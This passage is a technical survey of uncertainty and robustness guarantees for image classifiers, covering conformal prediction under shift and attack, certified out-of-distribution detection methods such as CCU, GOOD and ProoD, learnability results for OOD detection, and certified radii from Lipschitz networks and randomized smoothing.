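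Gibbs, Cherian and Candès handle a finite list of groups that may overlap. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the method as quantile regression in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*. The threshold varies with the input. For groups, it is the sum of one adjustable number for each group the image belongs to. Each calibration score adds a penalty of 0.95 per unit of distance if it is above its threshold and 0.05 per unit if it is below. Slightly raising the number for "night" reduces the total penalty by 0.95 per unit for each night score above the threshold and increases it by 0.05 per unit for each one below, so the total is lowest when about 5% of night scores are above the threshold. At the minimum, this holds for every group at once.

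Coverage guarantees for groups can be extended to weightings of the inputs. Lee and Ren show that conditional coverage is equivalent to keeping the weighted average miss rate at or below α for every non-negative weighting. A group corresponds to a weight of 1 inside it and 0 outside. A smoother weighting might give more weight to images that more closely resemble a given scene. Gibbs and colleagues require the condition only for a chosen class of weightings. Their guarantee is exact for combinations of finitely many functions and approximate for richer classes. It also covers some distribution shift, because a weighted average over the old inputs equals an ordinary average over a new source where each input's frequency is scaled in proportion to its weight.

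Lee and Ren's own method controls what they call the Lᵏ norm of the miss rate. For k = 2, this is the square root of the average squared miss rate, which gives more importance to places where the sets do badly. In the day and night example the average miss rate is 5%, but the L² norm is

√(0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²) = 13%

If the L² norm of the miss rate is at most 5%, then at most 6.25% of places can have a miss rate of 20% or more, while an average miss rate of 5% would allow up to 25%. The guarantee is distribution-free and holds for finite samples, but each "place" is a weighted neighbourhood rather than a single input.

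Bao and colleagues instead minimise the average squared gap between the miss rate and its target. Their method works with groups that are known only during calibration, such as racial groups when the deployed system may not use race. Their theorem limits how much worse the resulting sets can be than the best sets in a chosen family, so it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage in any particular group if that family is poor.

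### When exchangeability breaks

If the calibration images come from summer and the new image from winter, the new score no longer has a uniform rank. If snow pushes 30% of correct labels above the summer threshold, coverage falls to 70%, and the procedure does not detect the drop. Exchangeability can also fail when some examples are more closely related than others, as in the networks of linked items and patients clustered by hospital that Shen and Yu (2026) discuss in *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries*.

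An attacker can break the coverage guarantee by making a tiny change to the image. Robust conformal prediction restores coverage for all changes up to a stated size. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks whose scores provably can't change by more than L times the size of the change to the image. If an attacker can change the image by at most r, the method keeps every label whose score is at most q + Lr, where q is the ordinary cutoff. Any label in the ordinary set for the original image is then in the robust set for the altered one, so coverage is at least as high.

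On ImageNet, with a 90% coverage target and r = 0.02, the sets had 111 labels on average and 97.4% coverage. An earlier method based on randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of the image, returned all 1,000 labels. But r = 0.02 is tiny, since with pixel values from 0 to 1 it allows one colour value in one pixel to change by about five of its 255 steps.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reports much smaller sets using a single noisy copy of each image. The method adds random noise once to every calibration image and once to the new one, then raises the coverage target enough to offset the worst attack. At the paper's usual noise level, 90% coverage against changes of up to r = 0.12 requires calibrating for 93.6%. The ImageNet sets averaged 14.0 labels for r = 0.06 and 18.2 for r =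 0.12. Massena and colleagues used a different network, so the method may not explain the whole difference in set size. The guarantee is weaker than theirs because it averages over the added noise, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could defeat it.

Larger attacks make the sets grow until they are useless. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average set grew from 2.7 labels at r = 0.06 to 5.3 at r = 0.5 and all ten at r = 0.75. The last figure is partly due to the small calibration set. At r = 0.75 the method has to calibrate for 99.7% coverage, but 205 calibration images can support at most 205/206, or 99.5%.

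Someone who needs small prediction sets can instead leave them unchanged and certify how far an attack could reduce their coverage. Massena and colleagues do this with another labelled data set, and their bound holds for every attack size at once. They found a mistake of the same kind as overfitting in similar bounds from two earlier papers.

One way to handle a change in the data source is to guarantee coverage for every source within a chosen distance of the calibration data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested distances of 0.02 and 0.03 on ImageNet. The prediction sets were small but unreliable at 0.02, and increasing the distance to 0.03 made them reliable but overly large.

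Reweighting needs more knowledge but can be less wasteful. It assumes the right label for each input hasn't changed and that someone knows how much more or less common each input has become. Shen and Yu trace the idea to a 2019 paper on weighted conformal prediction. Suppose night images make up 10% of the calibration set but half of those in use. The method then gives each night score a weight of 5 and each day score a weight of 5/9 when it finds the threshold. Coverage returns to 95% on average, but the threshold varies as much as if the calibration set had about 360 images instead of 1,000.

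The new image also has a weight, which the method assigns to an infinite score because the right label is unknown. If that weight exceeds 5% of the total, the threshold becomes infinite and the set includes every label. With 1,000 calibration images whose weights add up to 1,000, this happens for any kind of image that is at least 53 times as common in use as in the calibration data. For a kind of image that the calibration source never produces, no finite weight is large enough, and the only valid set is the one that includes every label.

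## Low confidence on inputs unlike the training data

A classifier with M classes can express complete ignorance by giving each class a probability of 1/M. The road-sign network should do this for an out-of-distribution input, which is one from a different source than its training data, such as a chest X-ray. But ordinary networks often classify such inputs with high confidence, and a proof exists that this happens for inputs far enough from the training data.

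### Why ordinary networks become confident far away

Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction.

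1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the logit of class k is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, z_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k.
2. A network has finitely many units and so finitely many on-off patterns. They divide the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it.
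3. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number β, so that βx moves along a ray from the origin. Once the ray leaves a convex region it can't return, so it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
4. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is β(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l). If class k has the largest v_k · x, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

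The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights v in the same region, because two such classes could stay tied forever. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

Suppose there are ten classes and the leading logit gains 0.5 on each of the others whenever β increases by 1. Ignoring the constants, the confidence is 94% at β = 10 and above 99.9% at β = 20. Temperature scaling only delays this increase. If all the logits are divided by 10, the confidence reaches 94% at β = 100.

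The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because increasing β soon pushes an image's pixel values above 1, the maximum. But it does rule out a general guarantee of low confidence for unmodified ReLU networks. Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, have such a guarantee. In these networks, each training example adds a bell-shaped bump to the logits, so far from all the examples every logit is close to 0 and every class gets a probability of about 1/M. Hein and colleagues proved this too, and called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

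### Adding a model of the data

Meinke and Hein solved it by keeping the ReLU classifier and adding two models of where inputs lie. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), fits one density, p_in(x), to the training data and another, p_out(x), to a large collection of miscellaneous photographs that stands for everything else. Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps with adjustable centres and widths. If s_y(x) is the classifier's softmax probability for class y, CCU reports

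p(y | x) = [ s_y(x) · p_in(x) + (λ/M) · p_out(x) ] / [ p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x) ]

Here λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The result is close to the softmax probability when p_in is much larger than p_out, and close to 1/M when p_out is much larger. The formula never changes the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same.

The theorem requires every bump in p_out to be wider than every bump in p_in, and the training procedure makes the p_out bumps at least twice as wide. Narrower bumps fall off faster, so p_in/p_out tends to 0 as an input moves away from all the training data, and the probability of every class tends to 1/M. This holds however confident the ReLU network becomes, because its softmax output, which can't exceed 1, is multiplied by p_in.

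An input may have to be far from the training data before the network's confidence drops. For small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values, suppose the two densities are Gaussians with the same centre, one of width 1 and the other of width 2. Inputs drawn from the narrow Gaussian typically lie about 55 from the centre. The narrow density remains larger than the wide one up to a distance of about 75, but at 80 it is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the wide one. An unfamiliar image at a distance of 70 would therefore keep its full softmax confidence.

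CCU can also bound the confidence over a whole ball, meaning all inputs within a distance R of some input x₀. Let b be an upper limit on p_in/p_out in the ball. To compute one, move every centre of p_in closer to x₀ by R (or to x₀ itself, if it is nearer than that) and every centre of p_out farther away by R. No point in the ball can have a higher ratio than this. Since s_y is at most 1, the confidence everywhere in the ball is at most

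(1/M) · (1 + M·b/λ) / (1 + b/λ)

For M = 10, λ = 1 and b = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 × 1.1/1.01, or about 10.9%, barely above the 10% confidence of a uniform prediction. With b = 1, the limit is 55%.

Meinke and Hein used these balls to test other detectors. They generated 200 images of random noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/M (11% for ten classes). They checked that the balls contained no training or test images. They then searched each ball for the image that made each detector most confident, and counted a success if the detector's confidence on that image exceeded its median confidence on familiar images. The table gives success rates in percent. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers.

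| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training with generated images | 43.5 | 0 | 100 | 89.5 |
| ACET | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| CCU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outlier exposure trains a network to give all classes equal probability on a large collection of unrelated photographs. On CIFAR-10 it separated familiar images from unaltered noise with an AUROC of 98.8%, but the AUROC fell to 0 under attack. ACET, an earlier method from Hein and colleagues, also searches near each unrelated photograph for the image the network classifies most confidently, and trains on that image. It resisted nearly all the attacks, but there is no proof that it must. CCU's test error was 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6% and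 23.3% for the ordinary network.

The other methods did fail, but the test favours CCU because CCU's own certificates defined the balls. Random noise is also the easiest kind of unfamiliar image to handle, and a car's camera will never produce it.

### Certificates around real photographs

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) tested CCU on photographs of unfamiliar things in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. Their attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, which is hardly visible. For a CCU network trained on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the AUROC against CIFAR-100 photographs from 93.0% to 23.3%, and CCU's certificates gave no useful bound.

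The GOOD method trains the classifier using certified bounds on its confidence. For each unrelated training photograph, interval bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits on every unit's value that hold for all permitted changes to the photograph. The limits on the logits give an upper bound on the confidence, which training lowers. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, the trained network's confidence is provably below 22.7% after any permitted change.

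Bitterwolf and colleagues summarise many certificates with a guaranteed AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than the certified maximum for images near a random unfamiliar one. The guaranteed AUROC is 0 for a network without certificates.

GOOD worked best on house numbers. With changes of up to 0.03, its guaranteed AUROC was at least 97.3% for each of four unfamiliar collections, and its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. CIFAR-10 was harder, partly because the supposedly unrelated photographs included some of cats, ships and other CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence on all of them also lowered confidence on familiar images, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried applying the certified bound only to the easiest 80% of the photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar collection, this raised the ordinary AUROC from 70.0%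 to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 54.2% to 42.3%.

The 80% version was 90.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinarily trained network of the same design. But interval bounds become loose in deep networks, so GOOD has to use a fairly shallow one. A standard ResNet-18 is more accurate, at 95%.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this loss by separating the two jobs. Their system, ProoD, has an ordinary classifier of any design and a small certified network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability d(x) that an input is familiar. ProoD reports

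p(y | x) = s_y(x) · d(x) + (1/M) · (1 − d(x))

If interval bounds prove that d stays below D throughout a ball, the confidence there is at most 1/M + D·(M − 1)/M. For M = 10 classes and D = 0.2, this limit is 28%. The bound holds even if the classifier's softmax output is 100%, so the classifier needs no certificate.

ProoD also lowers confidence far from the training data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU outputs it receives are never negative. As those outputs grow along a ray, d(x) falls to 0 and the probability of each of the M classes tends to 1/M. This holds only if the outputs do grow, which they did in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

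The table shows their comparison for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images and changes of up to 0.01. All figures are percentages. "Attacked" is the AUROC after the strongest attack they found.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0 | 93.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4 | 99.3 | 4.6 | 0 |
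| GOOD, 80% version | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

ProoD is as accurate as an ordinary network, but its guaranteed AUROC is close to 50%, the value that random scores would give. This is still much better than 0, which is possible in the worst case because every unfamiliar image is altered. On larger photographs of nine types of animals, the guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it was only 19.7% against house numbers.

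ProoD's AUROC under attack is almost equal to its guaranteed AUROC, so better proof techniques would hardly help. The weakness is in the discriminator itself. Used alone to detect images of house numbers, it had a guaranteed AUROC of 65.6%, but its AUROC was only 72.6% even when the images were unaltered. In the combined system, Meinke and colleagues multiplied the discriminator's odds that an input was familiar by about 20, which kept ordinary detection strong but weakened the guarantee.

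An engineer also has to choose a threshold, and here the results are worse. Meinke and colleagues report that when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar images, no method, including theirs, could give a useful bound on the share of altered unfamiliar images that also get through.

Each certificate also covers only one image and slightly altered versions of it. ProoD can compute a confidence bound for any new image, but a low bound only shows that the altered versions would get low confidence too. If the network gives an unfamiliar image high confidence, no certificate reveals the mistake.

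### Detectors since then

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends certificates to standard detectors not trained for certification. It also cleans up altered images with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise.

Later work sometimes uses "provably" in a weaker sense. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) bounds a detector's average error when it trains on a collection of unfamiliar examples. One term in the bound measures how badly a detector that is perfect on that collection could do on the unfamiliar inputs it meets in use. If the collection contains only animals, a perfect detector of those animals might still accept every picture of a kitchen. More pictures of the same animals don't reduce this term, but new kinds of picture can. Yao and colleagues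 create new kinds by blending pairs of pictures. They prove that greater variety never raises the upper bound on the error, but not that the error itself falls.

Detectors without guarantees still miss many unfamiliar images, even unaltered ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) measures how far an input's internal representation would have to move for the network to choose another class, since unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepted an average of 25.8% of unfamiliar images, compared with 31.5% for softmax confidence and 23.8% for the best earlier method tested. The rate ranged from 5.7% for house numbers to 48.6% for photographs of places, so an average over a few datasets does not reliably predict the rate on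 another. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, the rate was 33.6%.

### Distance is not difference in meaning

CCU's theorem treats inputs as unfamiliar when they are far from the training data, but the distance between two images' pixel values doesn't reflect how much their meaning differs. In the earlier example of a small photograph with 3,072 values, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 5.5 but leaves a speed-limit sign readable. Changing a patch of 4 by 4 pixels by 0.5 moves it only 3.5 but could turn one digit on the sign into another. GOOD and ProoD instead measure the largest change in any single value, so turning one pixel from black to white is as large a change as replacing the whole image. Meinke and Hein rescale distances to fit the variation in the training data, but they still compare pixels.

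The term "out-of-distribution" also describes where an image came from, and two sources can produce the same image. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a digit classifier on handwritten letters it had never seen. GOOD separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%, but a handwritten "l" can look exactly like a 1, and then no function of the image can tell them apart. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.3, which is clearly visible, the guaranteed AUROC for letters was 3.3%.

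The set of unfamiliar inputs also differs from the failure region. The network may correctly read a sign in a sandstorm even if its training data included no sandstorms, and low confidence there would lower the answer rate without preventing an error. It may also misread a sign that closely resembles its training images, and CCU's guarantee doesn't cover that error because it applies only far from the training data.

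### When a detector can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call the task learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration. Their setting is harder than PQ learning, where the learner also sees unlabelled inputs from the new source.

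Learning is impossible when the sources overlap and their proportions are unknown. Suppose half of the familiar images are foggy, and the unfamiliar source produces only foggy images that look just like them. If 10% of inputs in use are unfamiliar, accepting foggy images gives an error rate of 10% and rejecting them gives 45%. If 50% are unfamiliar, accepting them gives 50% and rejecting them gives 25%. The right choice depends on a proportion that can't be learned from the training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar impossibility when AUROC measures success, so replacing the yes-or-no decision with a ranking doesn't solve the problem.

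Fang and colleagues conjectured that a detector would be learnable if some rule in a sufficiently simple class separated the sources perfectly. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved this conjecture in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Suppose the familiar source picks at random from a million numbers between 0 and 1, and the unfamiliar source always produces one other number. After 1,000 examples, at least 99.9% of the familiar numbers are still unseen, and nothing distinguishes them from the unfamiliar one. A detector that rejects unseen numbers will reject nearly all familiar inputs, while one that accepts them may accept the unfamiliar number too. The familiar source could have any number of possible values, so no fixed sample size is enough for every source.

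Garov and Chaudhuri prove that separation alone is not enough, even if the algorithm can choose when to stop collecting examples. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) for some pair of separate sources. For α = 10%, this lower bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes possible if every one of them is more than a known distance τ from every familiar input. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within τ of some training example. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, then for any chosen error rate, some fixed number of examples is enough.

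That number can be enormous. If an input is a single number between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, ten intervals of length 0.1 cover the whole range, and the detector needs an example in each relevant interval. With two numbers per input, covering the range takes 225 small squares. For images, the count grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and it would be manageable only if photographs occupied a tiny part of the space of possible images.

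Nobody knows a suitable τ for photographs, and the example of the letter "l" shows that some sources have no suitable τ. Many practical detectors measure distance in a network's internal representation, where the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs may be wider. But if the network represents a familiar and an unfamiliar image identically, a detector that uses only the representation can't separate them.

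Fang and colleagues also show that, for separate sources and standard fully connected networks, the task is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible 32×32-pixel colour images. With a single familiar class, the theorem also requires a model flexible enough to represent almost every way of dividing the possible images into familiar and unfamiliar.

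A more practical route is to restrict the unfamiliar sources in advance. When there are only finitely many possible familiar sources, Fang and colleagues prove that learning succeeds exactly when each one has a single classifier that is nearly the best possible both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany it. Checking this condition requires a list of what the network might meet, and no such list exists for a car on a public road.

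## Certified robustness of predictions and of confidence scores

A certified radius for an input x is a distance R such that the network provably gives the same answer for every input within R of x. Because this guarantee covers only inputs near x, it doesn't require a list of everything else the network might receive. Unless stated otherwise, distances here are L2 distances (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values), with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

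Certified accuracy at radius r is the fraction of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. If the road-sign network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and 600 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.5, then its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60%. Some or all of the other 350 may also be robust at that radius, because a small certified radius can mean either that a nearby image gets a different answer or only that the proof method is too crude to rule this out.

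### Bounding the network's arithmetic

Interval bound propagation, which GOOD and ProoD use to limit confidence, can also prove that an answer is stable. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The network outputs "stop" if h₁ − h₂ is positive and "give way" otherwise. For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.3, so the output is "stop". Now let each input change by up to 0.1.

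1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. h₁ therefore lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the answer is always "stop".

The same calculation proves that the answer stays "stop" for any change below 0.15 per input, but the answer actually stays "stop" for any change below 0.3. The method can't prove this wider range because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, even though h₁ is lowest when x₁ is small and h₂ is highest when x₁ is large. The bounds get looser with each layer, so engineers usually train a network specifically to keep its intervals narrow. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) reports that bounds based on linear relations between units are typically tighter, but that both methods need too much time and memory for complex networks.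 Exact verification avoids loose bounds but needs even more computation.

Lipschitz bounds use less detail about the network. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose a network with two classes decides by the sign of a score, the score for some image is 0.5, and K = 2. An attacker has to move the score by 0.5 to change the answer, which requires changing the image by at least 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.25. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest radius found by comparing the winning class with each of the others.

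Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it is often far larger than necessary. If each of ten layers stretches some direction by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 58, even if no direction is stretched by more than one layer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network almost entirely from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Each layer then has a constant of 1, so the product is also 1.

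Ordinary image networks combine neighbouring pixels with convolutions, which are weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, in which case it shifts the image. To preserve distances, LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing. An ordinary training step would make those matrices slightly non-orthogonal, so the training method multiplies each one by a small rotation instead. This requires little enough computation to be practical for a network with 2 billion weights. The largest earlier Lipschitz network in their ImageNet comparison had 86 million.

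### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of

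R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof compares two distributions of noisy images, one centred on the original image and the other on the altered image, a distance d away. Their overlap limits how much the probability of any answer can differ between them. At worst, p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and p_B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). In the example, both reach 50% at d = 0.64, so the original answer remains the most probable at any shorter distance.

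Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the method uses a lower confidence bound, estimated by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that this usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input. The number of runs also caps the radius. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A with a 0.1% risk of error is 99.93%, and for σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.60. With 100,000 copies it would be 1.91.

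Lin and colleagues' shortcut was up to 494 times faster on small devices. It treats the network as linear near the input, works out how noise would spread the logits, and samples from that approximate distribution instead of running the network. But the confidence bound covers only the sampling from the approximation, so the radius is not a guarantee about the real network unless the approximation is accurate.

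An engineer can also easily break the guarantee by accident, by discarding noisy copies on which the network has low confidence and putting the vote share among the rest into the ordinary formula. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) warns against this. If the engineer discards nine copies in ten and one answer gets 90% of the remaining votes, then only 9% of all noisy copies are kept and get that answer. The proof is about this 9%, because the share of copies kept can change when the image changes.

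Khilji and colleagues' simplest counterexample has a single input number and noise with σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy values below −1, which get label 0, and above 1, which get label 1. At an input of −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the surviving votes, so the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the majority label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using shares of all the noisy copies gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Using shares of only the surviving copies is safe if the set of surviving inputs is convex, but a confidence filter generally doesn't ensure that. For one published filter, Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside the supposedly certified radii.

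### How many photographs get a certificate

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with accuracy at radius 0 for comparison. The smoothing results come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). The smoothing methods use a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy of an image before classifying it. A dash means the papers give no figure.

| Method | 0 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
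|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 41.0 | – | – | 22.4 | – | – |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | – | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 56.0 | – | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | – | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At the smaller radius, exactly 36/255, LipNeXt improves only slightly on earlier Lipschitz networks, since one trained with extra generated images had already reached 40.7%. At radius 1, the improvement is larger, from 14.2% to 22.4%.

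Smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt at radius 1. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies no images at radius 2 because its certified radius is capped at 1.60. Dual smoothing tries to get around this trade-off by using a separate smoothed model to choose a noise level for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the distance within which the choice of noise provably stays the same and the distance within which the answer provably stays the same. Sun and colleagues report gains over an earlier adaptive method at radii up to 1.5. However, plain smoothing with σ = 0.5 did better than dual smoothing at every radius in the table except 2.

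LipNeXt needs one run of the network per image. On small CIFAR-10 images and one graphics card, Sun and colleagues found that ordinary smoothing took about 14 seconds per image and dual smoothing took 23 seconds.

A Lipschitz certificate is a worst-case guarantee, while a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%, because the noisy copies may be unrepresentative. Hu and colleagues consider this chance unacceptable where security is critical, and say that reducing it takes far more noisy copies. They seem to overstate the number needed, since cutting the risk from 0.1% to one in a million with the same 10,000 copies lowers the maximum radius for σ = 0.5 only from 1.60 to 1.50. Running time is a much better reason to prefer LipNeXt.

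These distances are all small. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a change of 36/255 can alter one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 150,528 values by about a tenth of a step each. A change of 1 can alter every value by two thirds of a step.

### A stable answer can be wrong

A certified radius proves only that a network's answer is stable, so a large radius does not show that the answer is reliable. If a classifier for ten equally common signs answers "stop" for every image, it has an infinite radius everywhere but is wrong 90% of the time. Cullen and colleagues give a version of this example in which a classifier gives the same answer with probability 0.75 whatever the input. Smoothing that classifier with σ = 0.5 would certify a radius of 0.34 around every image.

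An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. If the alteration moves an image of a stop sign well into the region where the network answers "give way", the certificate shows that further small changes won't alter that wrong answer. But if the received image has a certified radius of at least r, and the attacker could have changed the original by at most r, then the network would have given the same answer, right or wrong, for the original image.

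A small radius could still be a useful warning if wrong answers tend to lie closer to a boundary. Some evidence comes from Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, who smoothed a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and tested it on ImageNet. They report, for several radii, what share of images had a certificate and what share had both a certificate and the right answer. Subtracting the figures for neighbouring radii gives the accuracy in each range:

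| Certified radius | Share of images | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | 8.7% | 45% |
| 0.14 to 0.25 | 5.2% | 48% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 10.3% | 58% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 9.1% | 71% |
| 0.75 or more | 45.5% | 90% |

The remaining 21.2% of images had no certificate. The radius therefore predicts errors on unaltered images quite strongly, although one answer in ten was wrong even among the images with the largest radii. It adds no information to the vote share p_A, however. Smoothing usually replaces p_B by its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, and the radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which ranks images exactly as p_A does. Like any other confidence score, the radius needs a labelled calibration set before anyone can attach an error rate to it.

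The pattern may also fail under attack. Cullen and colleagues describe the idea that attacked images have smaller radii as a heuristic without theoretical backing. An attacker who knows that the operator trusts large radii can search for a wrong answer with a large radius.

### Certifying the confidence score

A proof that the answer stays the same doesn't stop an attacker from changing the confidence attached to it. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) altered ImageNet photographs by at most 2/255 per pixel value to lower the probability of the correct class as far as possible without changing any answers. This raised the calibration error of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 3.7% to 47.2%. A network trained on attacked images started with a higher calibration error, 9.0%, but the most damaging of their attacks raised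 it only to 13.5%.

Their defence uses a smoothed network whose confidence z is the average, over the noise, of the probability it gives its answer. An attack of size R can only move this confidence within the range

Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ)

For z = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, the confidence can range from 0.78 to 0.96. In practice the range is slightly wider, because z is an estimate. The worst possible Brier score occurs when every right answer has the lowest permitted confidence and every wrong answer has the highest. If ten answers all have a confidence of 0.9 and nine are right, the Brier score is 0.09 without an attack and at most 0.135 with one. This bound is certified, up to the small failure probability of smoothing, because the attack can't change which answers are right.

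The guarantee applies to the images in the test set. Extending it to future images requires adding a margin for sampling error. For the 500 ImageNet images that Emde and colleagues used, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of at least 0.055 at 95% confidence.

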